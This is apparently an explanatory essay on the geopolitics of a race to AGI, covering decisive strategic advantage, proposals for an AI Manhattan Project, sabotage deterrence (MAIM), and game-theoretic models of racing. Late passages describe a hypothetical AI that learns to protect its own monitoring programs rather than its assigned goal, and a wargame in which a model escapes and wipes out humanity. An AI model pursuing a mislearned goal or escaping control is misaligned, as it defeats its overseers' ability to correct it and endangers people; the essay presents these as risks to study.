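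Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%, which is right if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

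A leader would also depend on foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and would still be on course to outgrow the rest. Knowing this, other countries might accept terms of trade that let the leader keep pulling ahead.

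A bloc might be harder to hold together. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could unite a bloc, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Even a huge lead might fade once the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Forethought suggests the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. It leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

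### Weapons, hacking and surrender without a fight

Aschenbrenner's military argument rests on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition led by the United States destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, sensors and stealth. He expects superintelligence to bring about a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's.

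The comparison is incomplete because the coalition in 1991 had already built its weapons in large numbers and trained people to use them, whereas a country that has just invented a weapon may have only a prototype. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories might produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, so his military argument depends on his economic one.

Cyber operations depend less on manufacturing, because an attacker can copy software without building anything. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an older military by hacking it, even before their owner had deployed them widely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) likewise imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. They call this kind of power "subnuclear dominance", since the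 victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state that could also prevent retaliation would have a "strategic monopoly". Only a strategic monopoly fully meets Bostrom's definition, and Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would provide one.

A state with such an advantage might never have to use it. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He expects them to agree because they would know they couldn't win. But they would also have to believe the promise, and by then nobody could make the United States keep it.

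Economic dependence could have a similar effect without any threat. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without their own frontier AI could lose almost all their economic and political leverage. If a country's hospitals, banks and factories ran on another country's AI, its government would hesitate to defy the supplier. Forethought points out that a state could reach this position without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, so its rivals might have no obvious moment to resist.

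One historical test of what a state does with a military monopoly is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not conquer the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants disagreed about whether it could have. One thought the United States might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

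### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

If a lead of months could decide which country dominates the world, a government has a strong reason to spend whatever it takes to be first. Aschenbrenner adds that a large lead would be safer than a small one, because a United States that was two years ahead could delay for six months to make sure it could control its systems. A two-month lead would be too short to allow such a delay.

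In its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission listed this proposal first among the ten recommendations it considered most important, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole.

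The commission wanted to work through private firms, whereas the army controlled the original Manhattan Project. The executive branch would receive broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defence would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", a definition closer to superintelligence.

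In its chapter on emerging technologies, the commission argued that the country that leads in key technologies will shift the balance of power in its favour, particularly where being first brings an advantage. The chapter covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI, so this argument doesn't show why AGI alone deserves a Manhattan Project. The commission would need the stronger claim that a lead in AGI helps a country extend that lead.

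Two commissioners discussed the idea in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cited it among growing calls for the government to help secure AI research against Chinese spies. Aschenbrenner had gone further, predicting that the national security state would take charge and move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site sometime between late 2026 and 2028. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that his premises apply equally well to other technologies that never led to such projects. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) finds that his forecasts have been more accurate on computing and energy than on politics.

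### Why copying might keep rivals in the race

The best objection is that copying is easier than inventing. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post that accompanied Sytsma's report of the same name, notes that Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States its dominance in semiconductors. So the British precedent that supports Forethought's case also counts against it.

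Forethought takes this objection more seriously than any other. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, the company published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing time. Forethought believes the graph alone made such models much easier for others to reproduce. Companies that sell access to their AI also expose it to distillation, and a foreign buyer can take a robot apart to see how it works.

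Commercial incentives make secrecy harder still. AGI would supply plenty of mental labor, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany, and German factories would then build the new robots. To stop this, Washington would have to forbid sales that made Americans richer, and Chinese firms might take the customers instead.

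People who believe in a runaway lead reply that rivals would copy too slowly. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that people leak secrets and spy at an ordinary human pace. If the leader were making ten years' progress in one year, plans stolen a year ago would be ten years out of date. The commenter also expected a country further into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. This reply is weaker if the rival has good AI of its own, which could also search for secrets and study stolen designs at machine speed.

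The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues instead that one project could gain such an advantage even if progress were continuous and several rivals were close behind.

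Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls to hold back authoritarian countries. Those countries would be able to see such an effort.

Those countries would do better to respond early. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and had the follower start obstructing the leader's access to chips and other supplies once the gap reached five to one. The strongest obstruction prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where AI wasn't improving itself, but in only about 12% of cases where it was.

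## The case that rivals would attack before the leader could win

A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack while it still can. A promise from the rival to leave it alone might not help, because nobody could enforce it once the rival was stronger. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. James Fearon and Robert Powell used it to explain why governments sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have.

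Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable every year, such as influence over a region. If the declining state fights now, it can expect the equivalent of a permanent 40% share, after subtracting its losses from the war. If it waits, its rival will be stronger and fighting will be worth only a 20% share. From then on, the rising state will have no reason to give it more than 20%.

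The rising state can at most concede everything today, which would give the declining state a share of 1 now and 0.2 afterwards. If the declining state places weight δ on the future and 1 − δ on the present, this best possible peace is worth (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8δ. When δ exceeds 0.75, that is less than the 0.4 it would get from war, so no concession made today can make peace the better choice.

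War is still wasteful. If it is also worth 0.4 to the rising state, fighting destroys 0.2 of the prize, and both states would prefer a permanent split of 0.45 to 0.55. They cannot agree on this because both know the rising state would later break the agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell for the point that bargaining can fail this way even when each state knows the other's strength and intentions.

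The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of fighting now | Value of the later position | No deal works if δ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic example | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| The rising state will become all-powerful | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The decline in the basic example has only a 25% chance of happening | 0.4 | 0.35 on average | 0.92 |
| The rising state will become all-powerful, but can retaliate with nuclear weapons now | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 |

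Peace is therefore harder to keep with a rival about to gain a decisive strategic advantage than with one that is merely growing. Doubt about whether the advantage will ever arrive makes peace easier, and so does the prospect of nuclear retaliation. A rapid shift in power makes it harder. If the rising state will be far stronger within months, it has only those months to make concessions, so peace depends almost entirely on how it is expected to act afterward.

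### Why an American promise might not be enough

Patell and Guest apply this problem to the United States, which they think has some chance of acquiring AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks well before anyone else does. Washington could declare that it would never use such AI to threaten another country's survival. Breaking that promise would damage its reputation, but an aggressive government might accept the damage in return for lasting dominance, so it could make the same declaration as a sincere government and wait. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States benefited. A rival would also have to trust the next president as well as the current one.

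Rivals may also fear the American government because of abilities that only a company has. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers, who reacted to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest nevertheless think that restraint could work in realistic conditions. A rival government may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. Reassurance would then only have to reduce the rival's fear enough to make an attack unattractive, and it might only have to last until the rival caught up. In the hardest case, where everyone knows that the United States will soon be dominant, they think restraint would be difficult to make credible. Some of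 the measures that might make it credible depend on technology that nobody has invented.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A declining state that goes to war to protect itself risks heavy losses. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to try sabotage first. This prediction is the basis for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for AI dominance. The United States and China would threaten each other, and a state with weak AI but good hackers and missiles, such as Russia, could take part too.

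The threat escalates in steps. A state begins by spying on the rival's project to learn how far it has got. It may then interfere secretly, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that fails, it can mount open cyberattacks on the data centres or the systems that supply them. The next steps are physical strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, but the possibility of further steps gives the early ones more force.

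This kind of deterrence is stable only if each side knows what would provoke the other and can see roughly what the other is doing. Each side's projects must also stay vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spare data centres that only provide ordinary commercial services, and to build the important ones far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. That would limit the harm, but it might also make a strike more tempting. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a government could put possible targets near civilians to make an attack look more likely to escalate.

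The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to attack first rather than to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't need some things that nuclear deterrence does, such as certainty about who carried out an attack. A company that fears sabotage has reason to be cautious even if it would never learn who did it.

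### Whether the threat would work

Within days of the proposal's publication, three RAND researchers criticised it as a policy for the United States and China in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wrote that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

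Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attackers have easier options. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. They also believe the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years.

A single successful intrusion might be enough to delay a training run, while destroying a country's AI industry might take hundreds of strikes. The delay would be short if the company could move the work elsewhere. American companies have far more chips than Chinese companies, so they could replace a lost site more easily, which probably makes the threat weaker against the United States than against China. China could do more damage by cutting off Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but that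 would risk the war that sabotage is supposed to avoid.

Even a credible threat may not deter. RAND's researchers argued that a government gains little by giving up its programme to avoid losing it, since the programme is gone either way. But a government that stopped voluntarily would keep its data centres and could use them for other work. The researchers' other argument was that a government that could reach superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state under threat might choose slower, less alarming methods, and would have to divert money from research to protection. They also think MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state determined to race, which is a more modest claim than that no state would dare to try.

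Threatening to retaliate in kind might also fail to deter a saboteur. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If each country wrecked the other's data centres, the one behind might consider the exchange a success. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse, which would make escalation more likely.

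A harder problem for MAIM is that states need to see how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proposers acknowledge. Satellite images let Epoch AI estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, but they don't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Satellite images also wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI had an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra before the company disclosed it.

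Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes every race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They would improve visibility with AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify the location of chips. But a doctrine of attacking projects that look threatening makes mistakes about those projects more dangerous. The RAND researchers warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity.

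The two sides also disagree about red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at "intelligence recursion", which they define as AI research and development that runs entirely without people. David Abecassis objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the interval at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if it is short.

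MAIM's proponents also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The comparison makes MAIM look more workable than it is, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company can hand research over to AI gradually and in private. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the gap between American and Chinese capabilities as the threat to China, since superintelligence has no discrete threshold. A red line based on that gap would move whenever either country made progress, and neither government could measure the gap well.

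If the threat of sabotage did work, it might lead to a negotiated slowdown. Wildeford sets out the reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* before rejecting the strategy. China would probably expect its regime to do badly in a world dominated by the United States, so it would race while also threatening sabotage. Washington would then have to either keep racing and risk Chinese strikes, or give up some AI development in return for Chinese limits. On this reasoning, it would do better to concede, because war would be so harmful. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as the most realistic way to reach verified agreements, because states would have little reason to accept inspections without some pressure.

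These arguments rest on a disagreement about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, over a longer period and at different rates in different fields, so no single moment would offer one country complete dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If Mazarr is right, a rival that waits wouldn't lose everything and would have little reason to strike.

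Fearon, who helped develop the theory of the commitment problem, also doubts that AGI would justify an attack. In an essay in the Kreps and colleagues collection, he argues that a nuclear-armed country would remain extremely dangerous to invade even if its opponent had AGI. That depends on how well its nuclear forces would survive. But Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might therefore still attack.

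### Sabotage as an equilibrium

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, June 2026) uses game theory to study when the United States and China would choose to sabotage each other. It starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma that the two countries play once. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

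In Root's version, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, is mutual sabotage. The United States does better by sabotaging China whether or not China does the same, and China faces the same choice. A promise to cooperate would not change this unless breaking it carried a penalty.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Repeated play usually makes cooperation easier because each side can punish betrayal later. It doesn't here, perhaps because later punishment is a weaker deterrent when one player might win so completely that the other never gets another turn.

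When Root includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse of AI, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, the United States and China could have reason to cooperate on limiting that spread. This conclusion depends partly on how large each government thinks the shared dangers are. A government that dismissed them would still be playing something closer to the first game.

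In Root's models, sabotage can follow from sensible choices by both sides, but Washington and Beijing may not value the outcomes as the models assume. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials see the competition as gradual. A government that sees it this way has much less reason to sabotage its rival's data centres.

### Shortening the dangerous period

Sarah Kreps argues in the *International Security* collection that faster development could be safer because it would shorten the period before AGI arrives, which she thinks is the most dangerous. During that period, governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. They may assume the worst, as Washington and Moscow did during the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

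AGI might also help. Kreps imagines governments using it to simulate the domestic consequences of a blockade, or the economic harm that sanctions might do to the country imposing them. Rivals could keep separate systems but agree on how to test them and how to present their results. If both sides' systems produced similar warnings about a planned move, leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

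The argument depends on a moderate amount of openness. Kreps assumed that governments could observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but conceded that a country that revealed its progress might lose out to one that hid it. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrived in 2028 or 2029, as Hassabis has more recently forecast, the ambiguous period would be much shorter, but a shorter race would not make companies or armies more open.

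Powell's result is a more basic problem for Kreps's argument, because a declining state may attack even when it understands what is happening. If China learned for certain that the United States would dominate it within a year, that certainty would remove one of the doubts that make peace easier. Kreps's argument therefore applies better to wars that begin through misunderstanding. As for simulations, Mueller expects decisions about going to war to remain among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because so many factors affect them and there are so few past wars to learn from.

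Miles Brundage argues the opposite in the same collection, saying that competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

### Preparing to absorb an attack

Another approach is to make sabotage less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many choices open as possible for the leaders who will have to deal with the result, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

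Mueller's essay describes how a country could defend its data centres, hide them or make them harder to damage. It could also keep spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries, so that losing one site matters less. These measures have an advantage over threats because the rival doesn't have to guess whether the government will carry them out. But they cost money before any attack happens, and a company that believes AGI is close may resent any precaution that slows it down. An attacker can look for the weakest point, so protecting most of an industry may not be enough.

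Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would back this up with better intelligence, enough investment to keep level in AI, and protection for society, from power grids to disaster response. Mazarr acknowledges that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

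Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because being able to disrupt a project reassures rivals. Frelinger and Mueller want states to make their projects harder to disrupt. Protection is safer if power shifts slowly, because it reduces the rewards of sabotage without leaving the rival helpless. But if one country is about to become unbeatable, protection could persuade its rival that this is the last chance to attack. Mueller accepts that a government cannot maximize both its defenses and the vulnerability that would reassure its rivals.

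Some measures largely avoid this conflict. Being able to identify an attacker helps a country deter secret sabotage, and gives its rival no reason to feel less secure. Spare power supplies and chips don't threaten anyone either, although they could let a leader continue its AI work after a rival tried to stop it.

### What governments did about the bomb

Several times in the history of nuclear weapons, a government has feared that a rival would soon become much more dangerous. From 1945 to 1949, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs. Some people favoured at least threatening war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Hendrycks and colleagues mention. The American government didn't attack, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised American intelligence agencies, which had considered 1953 the most likely date.

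In the early 1960s, American officials considered action against China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about helping. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China had no nuclear weapons at the time of the decision, so fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain it. American leaders evidently thought an attack would be worse than living with a Chinese bomb.

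Israel made a different choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then pursued a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium, which the Gulf War interrupted ten years later. The Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment without an open attack, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles in return. These cases give MAIM some support, since governments did move from spying and covert sabotage to open force. They also count against it as a deterrent, because neither Iraq after Osirak nor Iran after Stuxnet gave up its nuclear programme.

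When Israel and the United States bombed Iraq and Iran, they were attacking militarily weaker countries that had no nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on American data centres would be much riskier. China would also be the country that was behind, whereas Israel and the United States were trying to preserve an advantage. Desperation can lead a weaker state to attack, as Japan did in 1941, but the nuclear cases suggest that the leader may be the more likely attacker.

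Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash reach a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They examine what creates pressure for preventive military action and apply that analysis to three scenarios. They judge the overall probability of war low, but think a state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack to keep it than its rivals would be to attack to prevent it. In the terms of the worked example, the leader becomes the declining state once others start to catch up, and AGI may lead it to expect smaller losses from fighting now.

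Supporters of MAIM can answer that a rival's superintelligence would be more dangerous to a state than a rival's atomic bomb was. The United States could tolerate a nuclear-armed Soviet Union because each could deter the other. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state with sole control of superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, and Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's superintelligence project or stealing its results. No historical case tests that belief, because no government has faced a rival on the verge of such power.

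Ukrainian drones have struck Russian data centres, but those strikes were part of an existing war, so they are little evidence of whether fear of AGI would start one. Mueller points out that the United States or China might also attack the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan, whatever either government thought about superintelligence.

### What crisis games can show

No government has faced the decision, so researchers have asked people to act it out. Predd and colleagues summarise six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, in which participants played American officials. The participants first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and wanted direct government support.

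The participants had to judge claims about both programmes that were hard to check. They wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself favoured countering Chinese progress or speeding up American work. Those more worried about safety would consider giving up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

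Participants who thought AGI would reward the first mover preferred aggressive action, which fits the theory. But the runs tested only American reactions. The designers wrote China's programme into the scenario, and nobody had to decide on China's behalf whether to strike the American company before it could use what it had built.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams act for governments and companies. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that races tended to be destabilising and that cybersecurity was often crucial. They also reported that players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. These agreements are some evidence that rivals may see alternatives to racing or sabotage, although the rules and the facilitators' choices affect which alternatives players notice.

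RAND has run many more exercises than the six. Girven, who works on the project, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, and says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". Such games can show that officials lack a way to test a company's claim, or that two experts who agree about the technology recommend opposite policies. They cannot show how often real leaders would choose war, because participants have only about two hours and know that nobody will die if they recommend a confrontation. A game with Chinese officials playing China would show more about Beijing's choices, but those officials would have good reason not to reveal when they would attack.

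## The case that a race to AGI endangers every state, including the winner

A government that reaches AGI first, without a rival attacking it on the way, could still lose control of the system. Its lead over other countries would not protect it then. It would probably be the first state to suffer, because the system would be running in its data centres and perhaps helping to run its army.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two ways control of an AI system could fail. Developers might give the system the wrong goal, or it might learn a different goal even though they trained it on the right one. As an example of the second, suppose engineers train an AI to defend military networks, and in every exercise it can succeed only while its monitoring programs are running. It may learn to keep those programs running rather than to defend the network, and nobody would notice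 the difference until an operator tried to switch the programs off.

Haste makes such failures more likely. A government in a race has reason to move researchers and chips from work on control to work on capability. If each model is much more capable than the last, methods that controlled the last one may stop working, and engineers will have little time to find new ones. A race also discourages investigating worrying test results, because the delay gives a rival time to catch up.

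TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a 2025 session of the game Intelligence Rising in Paris. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. With human-level AI close, no team spent anything on safety research. In the game's version of 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped and wiped out humanity. The game's designers think AGI is coming soon and is probably dangerous, and they wrote that view into the rules, so the ending is not evidence of how AGI would behave. The players' choices are more informative. They distrusted one another and put off the slow, expensive work of making AI safe.

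### Why the beliefs that justify racing may count against it

Katzke and Futerman work out what else follows from two beliefs that anyone who favours a race must hold, without estimating how likely loss of control is. One belief is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, a state that tried to win the race would have to get past three dangers in turn.

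The first danger is war, because a rival that held these beliefs about superintelligence might attack the leader's project. A rival that didn't understand what superintelligence could do wouldn't attack, but it wouldn't be racing either, and the leader would have no need to hurry. The leader could try to hide its project, but something that large uses too much electricity and too many chips to hide easily. The rival might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close, and the leader would not have the spare months that Aschenbrenner wants it to spend on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

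Spying creates a similar dilemma for the leader. If a rival can steal the leader's work, the leader's spending helps the rival keep up, but preventing theft gives the rival more reason to attack. Moving researchers and chips to a few guarded sites would make theft harder, but an attacker would then need to hit fewer targets.

A state that escaped attack would still risk losing control of its own AGI. A system able to overpower every other army could also overpower its owner's, so the possible loss is as large as the prize. Katzke and Futerman argue that believing AGI would give one state such an advantage also implies that loss of control is more likely. AI would have to improve extremely fast for that state to gain the advantage before others could copy it or intervene, and AI is hardest to control when it improves fast.

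This last step is less well supported. In a few runs of Sytsma's model, the leader pulled far ahead without self-improving AI. Katzke and Futerman think a slow route to dominance is unlikely, because the losing states would see it coming and the technology would spread. But a government that thought the slow route would work could want to race and still expect to have years to learn how to control its AI.

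The third danger is domestic. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project director or part of the security services, might have the same advantage over the country's citizens that the state had over its foreign rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that supporters of the race want to protect.

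Racing can be rational despite these dangers, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. In it, Washington is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that cut China's chance of building superintelligence to 5% would reverse the decision.

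Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration (reading the second player's payoff first, as their argument requires), each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9.

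People who want to race would dispute those payoffs. Someone who shared Aschenbrenner's confidence might value winning alone at more than 10, because they think victory would protect democracy and end the danger from rivals. The game would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma like the one in Root's paper.

### A model in which either game can occur

The model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), built for RAND, can produce either game, depending on how the prize compares with the risk. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated path that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will get AGI first. That country receives A, and the other receives B, what a country gains by adopting AGI that someone else developed.

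If both countries take the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country on the baseline path has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control. The last two columns of the table show the results for two cases in which A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%.

| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Country's expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
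|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.25 × 80 = 20 in this example. Which game the countries are playing depends on whether this reward is larger or smaller than c.

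When c is 10, the reward is larger and the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whether its rival accelerates (50 rather than 30) or not (70 rather than 60). Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if neither had accelerated.

When c is 30, a country whose rival stays on the baseline path does better by staying there too (60 rather than 50). If the rival accelerates, the country does better by accelerating too (30 rather than 10). Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and the difficulty is getting both countries to choose restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

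The payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival before it should hold back. It should do so if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is greater than the reward for racing divided by c. In the second case that threshold is 20/30, or two-thirds, much higher than the one in nine in Katzke and Futerman's illustration. If c were 200, a chance of just over 10% would be enough. When c is 10, even certainty that the rival will hold back is not enough, so inspections alone would not stop the race. A treaty would also need penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

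The model may be too favourable to racing because it assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the model, a country that joins a race already under way therefore adds nothing to the danger, but two hurried projects could well be more dangerous than one. If the second project added more than 20 to the shared cost in this example, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

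The model also treats the two countries as identical and assumes they agree about the prize and the risk. Suppose instead that one government thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 30. The first will accelerate whatever its rival does, and the second, expecting this, will accelerate too. So one government that dismisses the danger is enough to start a race. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan, told TIME in 2025 that most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was overblown.

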